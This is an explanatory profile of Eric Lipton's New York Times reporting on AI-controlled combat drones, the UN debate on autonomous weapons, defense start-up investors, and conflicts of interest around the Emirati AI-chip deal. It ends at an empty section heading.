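# Eric Lipton's New York Times reporting on AI weapons, AI chips and conflicts of interest

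## Who is Eric Lipton, and which stories about AI are his?

Eric Lipton is an investigative reporter in the Washington bureau of The New York Times. For much of his career he has written about how companies get what they want from government through lobbyists, campaign money or contracts, and more recently about officials who have their own business interests. He began covering artificial intelligence in 2023, with reporting on AI-controlled drones for the American military and the start-ups that sell them. In 2025 he and several colleagues investigated an agreement to give the United Arab Emirates access to advanced AI chips, and the private business ties of the officials involved. He mostly writes about AI as something that governments buy, license or let companies export.

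Lipton grew up outside Philadelphia, in a home that received three newspapers a day, and edited the student paper at the University of Vermont, according to Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper that interviewed him in 2015. After graduating in 1987, he worked for the Valley News in New Hampshire, then for about five years each at the Hartford Courant and The Washington Post. He joined the Times in 1999, covered Rudolph Giuliani's last years as mayor of New York and the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, and moved to the Washington bureau in 2004.

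People often, and fairly, describe Lipton as the winner of four Pulitzer Prizes, though two of them went to the Times staff. In 1992 he and Robert S. Capers won the explanatory prize for a Courant series on how the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror came to have the wrong shape. In 2015 he won one of the two investigative prizes on his own, as Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE, 2015) noted. He also contributed to the coverage of Russia's covert projection of power that won the Times staff the 2017 prize for international reporting, and to the work that won it the 2026 prize for investigative reporting.

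### The lobbying series

Lipton's series "Courting Favor", which won a Pulitzer Prize in 2015, shows his method better than any of the later stories because so much of its evidence is in documents. It covered the lobbying of state attorneys general. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue companies on behalf of its residents, often jointly with other states. These joint cases can be enormous, and one against the tobacco industry ended in a $206 billion settlement. Companies therefore had a strong reason to cultivate attorneys general. The lobbying rules for legislators mostly did not apply to attorneys general, so there was little public record of the contact.

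Lipton reported the series using open-records laws, which let the public request government documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Eric Lipton*, which reprints the stories, lists more than 6,000 emails from more than two dozen states, dozens of interviews, and visits to the resort conferences where lobbyists and attorneys general mixed. A Times reporter went uninvited to one of these, a California event for a Republican club with a $125,000 entry fee, and stayed until someone noticed. The Intercept (2015) called the series a masterpiece and credited the diligent records requests behind it.

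In October 2011, for example, Scott Pruitt, then the attorney general of Oklahoma, signed a letter telling the federal Environmental Protection Agency (E.P.A.) that its regulators were grossly overestimating the air pollution from new natural gas wells in his state. Lawyers for Devon Energy, one of Oklahoma's biggest oil and gas companies, had written the three-page letter, and Devon's chief of lobbying had delivered it to Pruitt's office. His staff changed a few words, copied the text onto state stationery and sent it to Washington. Lipton obtained the emails between Devon and the office. In one of them William Whitsitt, who ran the company's government relations, wrote "Outstanding!" and asked the office to pass Devon's thanks along to Pruitt.

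The emails show who wrote the letter, but not why Pruitt signed it. He told Lipton that he and his staff decided for themselves what was right, and that he consulted the industry to get information from experts. His position was popular in a state that depends on oil and gas. Lipton also reported that the attorneys general and the energy companies shared a philosophy about federal power, alongside at least $16 million in corporate campaign money that year. The documents are therefore consistent with the view that Pruitt would have fought the E.P.A. anyway. The concealment is harder to defend, because the agency received a regulated company's draft presented as a state's own judgment. Pruitt went on to run the E.P.A. under President Trump.

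In the series, Lipton also used documents to test denials. A large group of states had investigated the distributor of 5-Hour Energy, a caffeinated drink, and Lipton reported that Washington State's attorney general, Bob Ferguson, had phoned the company to ask for a contribution. Ferguson's spokesman called the allegation baseless. After The Times showed the spokesman an invitation to one of Ferguson's fund-raising events, he confirmed that Ferguson had made a personal appeal.

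### The stories on AI

The Pulitzer Prizes list seven articles for the 2026 staff prize, about how Trump, his family and his allies have profited from his return to power. Lipton has a byline on three. Other reporters wrote the remaining four, which cover Trump's demand for about $230 million from the Justice Department, his fund-raising, a Trump golf development in Vietnam, and the Securities and Exchange Commission's retreat from cases against cryptocurrency firms.

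With the earlier drone reporting added, Lipton's main work on AI and its surroundings runs as follows:

- **2023:** stories on AI-controlled drones and the start-ups that build them. They include the robot wingman, an uncrewed, AI-controlled aircraft built to fly and fight alongside crewed fighter jets.
- **April 29, 2025**, with David Yaffe-Bellany and Ben Protess: the rise of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm founded by the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. Strictly this is a crypto story. It earns a place as groundwork for the next one.
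- **September 15, 2025**, with Yaffe-Bellany, Bradley Hope, Tripp Mickle and Paul Mozur: the Emirati deals story, about the chip agreement and a $2 billion crypto transaction that benefited World Liberty.
- **November 20, 2025**, with Michael Rothfeld, Yaffe-Bellany and Ana Swanson: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's promotion of data centers, the huge computing facilities that run AI, while his family's companies earned fees from the same industry.

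He has also reported on Elon Musk and his rocket company, SpaceX. Lipton has covered the AI industry's influence through defense contracts and chip exports. No story on the list is mainly about lobbying in the narrow sense, meaning whom AI companies pay to lobby Congress and how much they spend.

Lipton's evidence changed as his subjects did. He had earlier used state open-records laws to obtain thousands of signed, dated emails. For the Emirati deals story, the reporters reviewed correspondence and interviewed more than 75 people, many of whom spoke only anonymously. For the World Liberty story, the Times had Nansen, a forensics firm, analyze purchases of the company's coin, because the public ledger of sales largely hides the buyers' names. Much of this evidence is harder for an outsider to check than a letter on state stationery, and the White House disputed several of the anonymous officials'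 accounts.

Lipton did not write the Times's well-known investigation of David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump had made his AI and crypto czar, though readers often credit him with it. The article was published on November 30, 2025. AlterNet's *'Tech bros out of control'* lists the reporters as Cecilia Kang, Tripp Mickle, Ryan Mac, David Yaffe-Bellany and Theodore Schleifer. TheWrap also counted five bylines and quoted Sacks's complaint about the five Times reporters investigating him. When KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, discussed the findings on its politics program, the guest from the reporting team was Mac. The article is also not among the seven in the 2026 prize package.

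The mistake is easy to make because Sacks is also a central figure in the Emirati deals story, which came out eleven weeks earlier, and Mickle and Yaffe-Bellany worked on both. His name also appears on the prize page, in the September article. But the two stories make different claims, so a response to one doesn't necessarily answer the other. Lipton and his colleagues wrote about Sacks's part in one negotiation and the permission he received to join it, while the November team wrote about his investments and his policy work more broadly.

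Lipton reports on conflicts of interest but doesn't campaign about them. In his three prize-winning stories from 2025, he endorses no bill and proposes no remedy. He gave interviews about his work in 2015, to Seven Days and for ProPublica's *The Times's Eric Lipton on DC's Ecosystem of Influence*, but they cover his career and the lobbying series, not his views on AI.

The sharpest criticism in the articles mostly comes from people Lipton and his colleagues interviewed. In the Emirati deals story, Brad Carson, a former Army under secretary who runs a nonprofit that advises the government on AI, objected to national security decisions that serve the commercial interests of the people making them. Kedric Payne, general counsel of the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, warned that the Lutnick family's business could reduce public trust in the government.

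The separation isn't complete, because the reporters also pass judgment in the newspaper's own voice. The April 2025 story describes World Liberty as "eviscerating the boundary between private enterprise and government policy". The Lutnick story also states that the reporters found no evidence that he intervened in policy discussions to drive business to his family, and the Emirati deals story states that they found none that anyone explicitly offered one deal in return for the other.

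### The ethics rules behind the stories

Federal conflict-of-interest law is central to both AI stories from 2025. An official has a conflict of interest when their public decisions could affect their own finances or those of their family or business partners. Having a conflict is not an offense, and most wealthy appointees arrive with several. But officials may not take part in government matters that could affect their own financial interests, and breaking that rule can be a crime. Ethics rules also restrict work on matters that could benefit an official's relatives. The president is exempt, as Trump has pointed out, but his appointees are not.

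Much therefore depends on what counts as participation, which is the standard in the rule. When the Times asked about Witkoff's role in the chip talks, a White House spokeswoman said that he was "briefed" but "did not participate". Under the rule, an official who only hears about a negotiation is in a different position from one who argues for an outcome, and several officials told the Times that Witkoff had argued for one.

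The simplest remedy is recusal, which means staying out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. It works well when the conflict is small, but badly for someone like Lutnick, whose family companies deal in securities, real estate, cryptocurrency and data centers. A commerce secretary who stayed out of every decision affecting those fields could do much less of the job.

Divestment, selling an asset to remove a conflict of interest, goes further, but it takes time, and the conflict lasts until the official has finished. Lutnick announced in May 2025 that he was turning over his ownership to his children, but he did not complete the transfer until early October. Until then, he still had a financial interest in parts of the business while running the Commerce Department. Transferring companies to family can also end an official's personal stake while leaving the official's children with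 a great deal to gain.

The third route is an ethics waiver, which gives an official written permission to take part in decisions that could affect their own holdings. The conflict-of-interest law would otherwise forbid this. One argument for granting a waiver is that the holding is too small to matter. The White House counsel, David Warrington, made this argument in March 2025 when he signed a waiver for Sacks, writing that Sacks's personal AI investments came to less than 2 percent of his total holdings. Outsiders don't know the total, so they can't work out the dollar amount from that percentage. Waivers can also be partial. Lutnick's covered the period before he finished divesting, and it let him work on certain policies that might benefit the family firms but kept him off specific deals involving them.

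Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public (2025) that the effect of Sacks's waivers was "like a presidential pardon in advance". The government tells the official to go ahead with something that would normally violate a criminal statute and promises not to prosecute. Clark considers these waivers a sham, so her comparison is not neutral, but it captures something about how waivers work. Once a waiver covers a decision, the argument is mainly about whether the White House had good reason to sign it, rather than whether the official broke the law.

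Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary federal adviser who may keep outside work and is subject to looser ethics rules than regular staff. He went on working at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he had helped to start. How much looser the ethics rules are is disputed. The advocacy group Public Citizen, which called for his resignation in *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, treats the status as an exemption from important disclosure requirements and anti-corruption laws. Sacks's lawyer accused the Times of a "willful misunderstanding" of the status. It did not free him from the basic ban, or he would not have needed Warrington's letter.

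## What did he report about AI-controlled drones and the companies that build them?

For his 2023 stories, Lipton visited a base where the Air Force was testing a drone flown by AI software, and he followed the United Nations debate over whether to restrict such machines. He also looked into former Pentagon officials who had joined the investors backing drone start-ups. His figures describe 2023 plans, some of which have since changed a good deal.

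### The robot wingman

In *A.I. Brings the Robot Wingman to Aerial Combat*, Lipton (2023) reported from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where the Air Force was testing the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an experimental pilotless jet built by the defense contractor Kratos. The Valkyrie takes off with a rocket engine and can carry missiles. The military's own machine-learning software had flown one for the first time on July 25, in a three-hour sortie, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023).

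Maj. Ross Elder, a test pilot, flew an F-15 within 1,000 feet of the drone that month and watched whether it reached its assigned speeds and altitudes. The drone carried no weapons. Elder could not communicate with it directly, but he or the test team could shut off the AI and leave a basic autopilot running.

Elder summed up the drone's training by telling Lipton that it "wants to kill and survive", but its software largely followed scripts that the Air Force had developed by running millions of computer simulations. Later versions would have to perceive their surroundings and cope with enemies who tried to fool them, such as by disguising a target. The Air Force also planned a test in which the Valkyrie would chase a simulated enemy over the Gulf of Mexico and work out its own strategy. DefenseScoop's *Latest Valkyrie drone flight test focused on AI-enabled air combat* later described neural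 networks flying a real Valkyrie against simulated opponents.

In combat, the AI would gather data from its sensors, identify threats and valuable targets, and request a human pilot's permission before firing. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a human approving each attack, so a drone that works this way is not one. Maj. Gen. R. Scott Jobe, who had been setting the program's requirements, said a human would always decide when and how to engage an enemy.

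When Lipton asked whether Air Force drones might one day strike without approval for each attack, a Pentagon spokeswoman called the question too hypothetical to answer. The Pentagon said in a statement that any such drone would have to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording doesn't require a human to approve every strike. Pentagon policy already allowed weapons that use lethal force on their own if a special panel had reviewed and approved them. Officials could therefore drop the pilot's sign-off from the planned design without rewriting the policy.

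The Air Force planned to build 1,000 to 2,000 of these aircraft for as little as $3 million each. The cheapest would probably fly only one mission. A House of Representatives estimate put the more sophisticated ones at up to $25 million. That is still far less than an F-35 fighter, which costs $80 million according to BigDATAwire (2023), a trade publication that retold the story. BigDATAwire also listed the Valkyrie among the $25 million aircraft, which Lipton had not done. The Air Force wanted $5.8 billion for the program over five years. It intended to buy the aircraft and the software separately, so start-ups such as Shield AI and Anduril could compete to supply the AI without building a jet.

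The pilots' doubts were mostly about trust. A pilot and a wingman depend on each other to stay alive, so each needs to know how the other will react. In one test the Valkyrie went into a series of rolls, and Elder at first thought something had gone wrong. But continuous rolling gave the infrared sensors a clearer picture, and the team later concluded that the maneuver had helped the mission. Lipton presented this as a story about getting used to an odd partner. It also raises a harder problem for supervising such a drone, because an expert flying beside it could not immediately tell a good tactic from a malfunction.

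Air Force officials compared the situation to automatic collision avoidance, which pilots had resisted until evidence showed that it saved lives. They admitted that combat drones would be a bigger hurdle and estimated that a working AI system for air combat was five to ten years away. Lipton was also skeptical because the Pentagon had what he called a "miserable record" of building advanced software, and because the two generals in charge of the program were being moved to other jobs.

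### Jamming and the talks at the United Nations

A pilot flying nearby may be able to approve each of a drone's attacks, but this gets much harder when the enemy can cut the radio link. Operators on the ground flew most drones in Ukraine by watching a camera feed and sending commands by radio. Russian forces jammed those radio signals and the GPS signals that drones use to find their position. In September 2023, Lipton explained on Fresh Air's *'NY Times' reporter details the struggle within the military* that the jammed drones fell out of the sky. Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month to jamming and enemy fire. According to Foreign Affairs (2024), electronic warfare units could also locate the operators so that troops could attack them.

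A drone that navigates and finds targets with its own software doesn't need the link to its operator, so the enemy has to find and destroy the drone itself. But once the link is lost, nobody can approve an attack. Designers can program the drone to go home when that happens, which lets a jammer defeat it, or to attack without permission. A military can feel pressure to allow such attacks even if it would prefer to keep people involved in every decision.

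In August, Air Force generals had said that humans would approve lethal action "at least initially", in Lipton's paraphrase. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, gave a much clearer answer in *As A.I.-Controlled Killer Drones Become Reality, Nations Debate Limits* (Lipton, 2023). He said that the machines would eventually need the power to take lethal action on their own, with people overseeing how the military deployed them. He called this "the difference between winning and losing", and he didn't expect America's enemies to hold back. His statement is probably the most important thing in Lipton's drone reporting, because he was the civilian head of the service that was buying the wingmen.

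Lipton's story, published on November 21, 2023, was mainly about the countries that wanted to prevent this, including Austria, Argentina, New Zealand, Switzerland and Costa Rica. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots shared their aim. Some of their proposals would have banned autonomous weapons that target people. Others would have required "meaningful human control" and limited where and for how long the weapons could be used.

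The United States, Russia, Australia and Israel argued that the world needed no new law for now. Joshua Dorosin, the State Department's chief international agreements officer, told negotiators that his delegation would find it very difficult to accept the word "must". The Americans favored nonbinding guidelines, arguing that existing law already forbids weapons that target civilians or harm them disproportionately. A Russian delegate, Konstantin Vorontsov, backed the American position and said human control was not his country's priority. China was willing to discuss legal limits, but arms control advocates told Lipton that China wanted to define those limits so narrowly that they would hardly matter.

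Dorosin also objected to "meaningful human control" as too vague. His delegation preferred "within a responsible human chain of command". The American phrase is no more precise, and it sets a different requirement. If an officer sends a hundred drones to hunt for tanks in a valley, the attack is within a chain of command even if no person ever looks at a target, but people could disagree about whether anyone has meaningful control over it.

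On other points the two sides were closer. The United States was refusing to be bound by rules that partly resembled the Pentagon's own policy, which already confined autonomous weapons to a defined area and a limited time and required that personnel be able to shut down an AI-controlled weapon that did not work as intended.

Alexander Kmentt, Austria's chief negotiator, won a vote that autumn for a report by the UN secretary-general on autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon's Rush to Deploy AI-Enabled Weapons* (Klare, 2023), an article for The Nation, gave the result as 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Klare dated the vote to October 12, and Lipton to early November. The vote changed little, because detailed negotiations stayed with a committee in Geneva that works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. That committee gave itself until the end of 2025 to keep studying the subject.

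### Would autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes?

The American delegation argued that weapons with computers and autonomous functions had already reduced harm to civilians by applying force more precisely. This is plausible for guided weapons, but it mostly concerns whether a weapon hits its intended target, not how that target is chosen. People are not reliable at choosing targets either. Scholastic, which adapted the wingman story's material for a classroom magazine, added an example from Afghanistan in August 2021, when an American drone piloted remotely by humans mistakenly killed 10 civilians, seven of them children.

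So a fair test would compare the mistakes that people and software make in the same conditions, and none of the officials Lipton quoted offered one. Software might well be better than people at recognizing a warship in open water but worse at telling a fighter from a farmer. *¿Cuáles son los riesgos del armamento que funciona con IA?* (Cruz, 2024), a Spanish summary of a companion explainer, reports that some military contractors themselves said fully autonomous AI attacks were still years away because the most advanced algorithms were not reliable enough.

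The argument from speed is strongest for defense. Since the 1980s, Navy ships have used the Aegis system to detect and track incoming missiles, because an attack may leave a person very little time to think. Thomas X. Hammes, a retired Marine officer at the National Defense University, went much further. He told Lipton that democratic countries had a "moral imperative" to build autonomous weapons, because fighting a major war without them would mean many deaths and perhaps defeat. Like Kendall, he assumes that the other side will use them. If so, a country that restrains itself alone takes a real risk, but every country also has a reason to want a rule that binds its enemies too.

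Kmentt's answer to people who doubt such rules was that murder laws are worth having even though some people commit murder. The comparison is weaker than it looks because violations of a weapons treaty could be hard to detect. Cruz's summary describes the Switchblade 600, an American drone that circles over an area, finds a tank and waits for a human to approve the attack. The maker could remove the approval step, and an inspector might then have great trouble telling a legal drone from an illegal one, since the difference could lie entirely in the software. A treaty might still discourage governments from openly buying such weapons, but they would have reason to suspect one another of cheating.

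Critics told Lipton that these weapons would eliminate people's direct moral role in deciding to take a life. The United States cited the chain of command in response, which does identify someone to hold responsible. But that answer is less convincing if the commander who launched the drones could not have predicted what they would do.

Critics also feared that governments would use force more readily when their own soldiers were not at risk, and that fighting would escalate faster. *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried* (Klare, 2024) took this argument furthest. Klare, The Nation's defense correspondent, doesn't mention Lipton in either article, but he covers the same programs and is much more hostile to them. He complained that both sides of the debate had ignored "emergent behavior", by which he meant that a swarm of drones could settle on tactics nobody had programmed.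 For instance, the swarm might attack communications facilities that an enemy also uses for its nuclear forces.

Klare also imagines swarms that turn on their own side, but he offers no evidence that this is likely. He has better support for his narrower worry that interactions between autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation. He quotes a 2021 report in which a national commission warned of this risk, even though its leaders wanted the military to adopt AI quickly. In Lipton's August story, Elder was already watching the Valkyrie for emergent behavior, though with only a single unarmed aircraft.

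### The start-ups and their investors

The start-ups complained mainly about how the Pentagon buys things. Lipton explained on Fresh Air that the military normally plans a budget, asks Congress for the money, writes detailed requirements, invites bids and then waits for a company to build the product. This can take five years. The new companies had already built their products with investors' money and wanted to sell them right away. Saildrone, which makes uncrewed surveillance boats, offered to keep the boats and sell the Navy the data.

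Many start-ups ran short of money between building a working prototype and winning a large contract, a gap their executives called the "valley of death". Investment in American defense start-ups rose from less than $16 billion in 2019 to $33 billion in 2022, according to the news report *Silicon Valley chiefs urge Pentagon procurement overhaul*. The Pentagon was still slow to buy, as Somerville (2024) reported in The Wall Street Journal.

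Lipton sympathized with part of this complaint. He had visited a Navy operation in Bahrain that ran several dozen uncrewed vessels, and he said it cost less per year than the fuel for one destroyer. Meanwhile, Congress kept adding billions for ships that the Navy had not requested. The start-ups were competing with companies experienced in lobbying Washington, such as the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, whose lobbyists included Trent Lott, a former senator from Mississippi, and Dick Gephardt, a former House Democratic leader.

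Lipton's *New Spin on a Revolving Door*, published on December 30, 2023, covered former officials working for the start-ups' investors. Its opening, reproduced on Slashdot, describes a gathering of defense leaders at the Reagan Library in California, where former officials now represented venture capital firms. The Times identified at least 50 former Pentagon and national security officials who worked for such investors, most of whom had left government within the previous five years. It confirmed that many of them were still in regular contact with Pentagon officials or members of Congress, pushing for policies or spending that could benefit the companies their firms had invested in.

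The Times also published a list of names. The blog post *Do venture capitalists want forever war?* (2024) reprints part of it, including Mark Esper, a former defense secretary who was at Red Cell Partners. The US Innovative Technology Fund had hired former secretaries of the Army and the Navy, and it held stakes in Anduril and Shield AI.

The investors had already got some of what they wanted. ArnoldIT's *Remember Ike and the MIC* (2024), a blog post about the story, highlights two changes. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, now reported directly to the defense secretary. The government had also dropped a ban on small-business grants to companies majority-owned by venture capital firms. Both changes are defensible as policy, and it's hard to know how much the former officials contributed to either.

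The public would have had trouble finding out because, as Texas Standard noted in a radio segment on the story, these advisers often did not register as lobbyists. Two people at the Chertoff Group were among the few who had, according to the Times's entry on the firm, which the group quotes in *Eric Lipton of the NY Times writes about The Pentagon Road*.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, reviewed the list and said that the trend made President Eisenhower's warning about the military-industrial complex "seem quaint". She had been making this case before the story ran, including in a July 2023 letter that described a new Pentagon investment office as already "too cozy" with private investors (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023). At least two of the listed firms seemed happy with the attention. The Chertoff Group posted its entry above an invitation to book a consultation,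 and Shield Capital posted the list in its news section (*The Pentagon Road to Venture Capital*, 2023). Neither firm disputed anything in the list in its post.

Later research supports some of Lipton's concern but not the worst version of it. In *From D.C. to VC*, Eliet-Doillet (2025) cites his story and studies more than 400 people who moved from all parts of the federal government into venture capital. Start-ups that got a former official as a lead investor or board member won about $1 million more in federal awards over five years, compared with an average of $0.26 million. To test whether the former officials caused the increase, she used the 2019 government shutdown, which pushed more officials into the job market for reasons unrelated to any start-up's prospects.

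Eliet-Doillet concludes that investors hire these former officials mainly for their skills, partly because she found little increase in a company's awards before the official joined. Such an increase might have meant that the job was a reward for past favors. But this test can't detect favors that former colleagues do afterward, and another of her results suggests such favors. Former officials are barred from lobbying their old office for a year. The companies they joined received almost no awards from that office during the ban and began receiving them once it ended, while they received awards from other offices throughout. She reads this as a sign that access matters as well as expertise. The Times made the same point about people who were still talking to their old colleagues.

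### What has happened since

On June 17, 2026, the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to produce the first group of robot wingmen, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000, which is the low end of the range in Lipton's story. Kratos, whose Valkyrie Lipton had watched, was not among the five companies that competed to build the aircraft.

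The 2023 price estimates have held up less well. The actual price is classified, but an Air Force official said it meets the goal of about a third of the cost of an F-35, which Breaking Defense's *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (2026) puts at just under $30 million. That is near the top of those estimates or a little above them, and about nine times the $3 million that made the idea sound so cheap. The comparison is slightly unfair, since these first aircraft are for air-to-air combat and simpler ones may follow. For fiscal 2027, the Air Force requested about $1.4 billion for development and nearly $1 billion to buy aircraft.

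The Air Force still plans to buy the software separately. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply it. The first six-month round is due to end in December 2026, and a final choice is due by summer 2027. The technology still has problems. A General Atomics prototype crashed in April 2026, and test flights stopped for about six weeks until the company had a software fix. The Air Force said the crash did not affect its decision.

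Anduril's success makes it harder to describe the start-ups as outsiders. The company says it is the first new entrant to win a fighter program since the 1970s, GovCon Wire reported. The Pentagon has also begun putting public money into venture capital funds, including $150 million for one that invests in maritime technology (Mathews, 2026, *The Pentagon is committing $150M to a maritime-tech VC fund*). The industry is still asking for more. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes a 7,000-word Anduril manifesto on Pentagon buying and calls for deregulation from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns of a second "valley of death," in which companies that have reached production fail to win a lasting place in the budget.

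Diplomacy has moved more slowly. In May 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a legally binding agreement by 2026 to regulate and ban these weapons. UN News (2025) reported that the talks were still going on that June, 11 years after diplomats first met on the subject.

A primer reprinted by the Connecticut Debate Association (2025) says that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. It adds that the United States was not known to have any in its inventory, and that some military leaders had said the country might have to develop them if its competitors did. The Air Force's June 2026 announcement calls the new wingmen "semi-autonomous" but does not specify who must approve an attack.

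## What did he report about officials with business interests in technology?

Most of the former officials in Lipton's drone reporting had left government before they went to work for investors. In 2025 he began writing about people who held government roles and business interests at the same time. Elon Musk was the most prominent, although Lipton's reporting on him had little to do with AI.

In February 2025 Lipton and his colleagues published "Elon Musk's Business Empire Scores Benefits Under Trump Shake-Up". Musk was then leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut federal spending and staff. Lipton told Democracy Now! that the government had committed more than $15 billion to Musk's companies over a decade, $3.8 billion of it in 2024. Most of the money came from the Defense Department and NASA, which depend on SpaceX to launch almost everything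 they put into orbit.

Federal agencies were also handling dozens of investigations, lawsuits and complaints involving Musk. The Federal Aviation Administration was examining the explosion of a SpaceX Starship rocket, which had dropped debris over the Caribbean, while deciding whether to allow 25 Starship launches a year from South Texas. Lipton had attended a launch there in June 2024 and afterward found that debris had destroyed the eggs of threatened birds.

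The reporters looked at more than ten agencies and found no case in which Musk had used DOGE to stop an investigation of his own businesses. But Musk did benefit from decisions Trump made. Trump had removed a member of the National Labor Relations Board, which had about 24 open cases involving Musk's companies, and the board no longer had the quorum it needed to act. Trump had also fired the chairwoman of the Federal Election Commission, which was investigating Musk's campaign spending. The conflict-of-interest law covers an official's own actions on specific matters, so it doesn't easily apply to general disruption that happens to stall a case.

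The White House said Musk would identify his own conflicts of interest and excuse himself from those matters. It told the Times that he was still filling out a financial disclosure form, which would stay confidential, as the law allows for an unpaid special government employee. Musk told reporters that he knew of no organization more transparent than DOGE. Lipton thought outsiders couldn't judge whether Musk was obeying the law, because there did not yet seem to be an ethics letter listing the matters he had to avoid.

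### Two deals with one sheikh

Lipton and four colleagues had much more material for their story on the Emirati deals, which the Pulitzer Prizes reprint in full. The story centers on Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. He oversees $1.5 trillion of the country's wealth, controls the AI and technology company G42, and chairs MGX, an investment firm that G42 helped establish.

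G42 needed advanced chips, mainly Nvidia's, and American export controls limited how many it could buy. The Biden administration had approved only a small number, through a supervised deal with Microsoft. Biden officials worried that China might get access to Emirati data centers and use them to build better weapons, since G42 had Chinese business partners and the Emirates had held exercises with the Chinese military. Alan Estevez, then an under secretary of commerce, recalled telling the sheikh that he would have to choose between the United States and China.

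Steve Witkoff had never worked in diplomacy before Trump made him an envoy, but he already knew the Emiratis, who had invested in a New York hotel that his real estate company had bought. A lawyer on that deal, Marty Edelman, was now G42's general counsel. In September 2024, Witkoff, Trump and their sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm.

Sheikh Tahnoon came to Washington in March 2025 to seek more chips. Cabinet members and technology executives visited him at an Emirati compound, and Witkoff sat beside him at a dinner Trump hosted. Days later, on March 25, Witkoff's son Zach announced that World Liberty would sell a stablecoin called USD1, aimed at "sovereign investors and major institutions". On March 31, the White House counsel signed David Sacks's ethics waiver.

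Several officials wanted tighter export rules, including David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, whose plan would have restricted foreign access to the most advanced chips for at least a year. In early April, Trump fired Feith and five other council officials after meeting for about 30 minutes with Laura Loomer, a conservative activist. Loomer said she objected to Feith partly because of his father's politics, and that her objection had nothing to do with chips. With Feith gone, Sacks became a key figure in the negotiations.

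At a crypto conference in Dubai in May, Zach Witkoff announced that MGX would use USD1 to invest $2 billion in Binance, a giant crypto exchange. Two weeks later, Trump announced the chip agreement in Abu Dhabi. He did not publicly mention the transaction with his family's company.

The agreement had grown by then. An earlier proposal would have let the Emirates have about 100,000 chips a year. A new one, emailed to American negotiators in early May, raised that to 500,000 and set aside 100,000 of them for G42, as many as the earlier proposal had offered the whole country. In return, the Emiratis would spend hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States over a decade, according to the Trump administration.

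Some officials thought the White House was asking for too little. They wanted the Emirates to promise at the outset to cancel military exercises with China or to stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. Sacks replied that more demands could prevent a deal and that negotiators could settle the security terms later. He argued for selling the chips on the grounds that Gulf money would pay for some country's AI industry, and that America's was a better choice than China's. This is a serious argument that many technology executives shared, but it doesn't explain why the guarantees had to wait. His colleagues feared that his open enthusiasm had weakened their negotiating position.

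### How the stablecoin deal made money

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed price, usually one dollar. A customer gives the issuer a dollar and gets a coin. The issuer invests the dollar and keeps the yield.

MGX bought USD1 coins with $2 billion and used them to pay Binance for its investment, while World Liberty held the dollars. An issuer has to return a dollar for each coin that a holder cashes in, so World Liberty's profit was only the income on the money in the meantime, which the Times put at tens of millions of dollars a year. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority, cites a Bloomberg estimate that a 4 percent yield would bring in $80 million annually, with about $30 million of it going to the Trump family.

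The income would last only as long as Binance kept the coins. In July 2025 it still held more than $2 billion in USD1. Binance also wanted things from the government. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, who had pleaded guilty to failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering, was seeking a pardon. Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

MGX said it had compared several stablecoins and chosen USD1 for its suitability, the assets behind it and its compliance history. USD1 had only just come on the market, so its compliance history must have been short.

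### Sacks's part and the waiver

The White House counsel, David Warrington, based the waiver partly on the small size of the AI holdings, which he put at less than 2 percent for Sacks and less than 1 percent for Craft Ventures. He also noted that Sacks and Craft were selling almost all their remaining AI stakes and expected to finish by the end of June. Warrington added that Sacks brought "a unique and invaluable perspective". A Craft spokeswoman later said Sacks had completed the promised sales, but she would not say when.

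If the percentages are right, a rise in AI shares would probably have added only a little to Sacks's wealth. But his colleagues also worried about who had invested in Craft. Its early investors included the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which Sheikh Tahnoon now oversees, and the sovereign fund of Saudi Arabia, another country that wanted chips. A venture capitalist who may one day raise money from the same funds has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and selling AI shares doesn't remove that reason. Craft's spokeswoman said the Emirati money was a "tiny percentage" of its funds. The White House said that Sacks had no financial interest in the chip deal and had known no Emirati representatives before joining the government.

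The Times and the White House also disagree about when Sacks joined the talks. According to the Times, he argued for nearly unlimited chip sales to the Middle East, given proper safeguards, in meetings that began in late April. Emirati diplomats attended one of them. The White House said he did not join the negotiations until May. Both dates fall after the waiver, so the dispute is mostly about how much he shaped the larger offer.

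An earlier meeting matters more for the ethics question. Less than two weeks before Warrington signed the waiver, Sheikh Tahnoon announced that he had met Sacks in Washington to discuss AI "investment opportunities". The White House called the meeting one of a series of "meet-and-greets". If the two men discussed only general matters, Sacks did not yet need a waiver. The reporters published no account of the conversation that would show whether he needed one.

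### How strong is the evidence?

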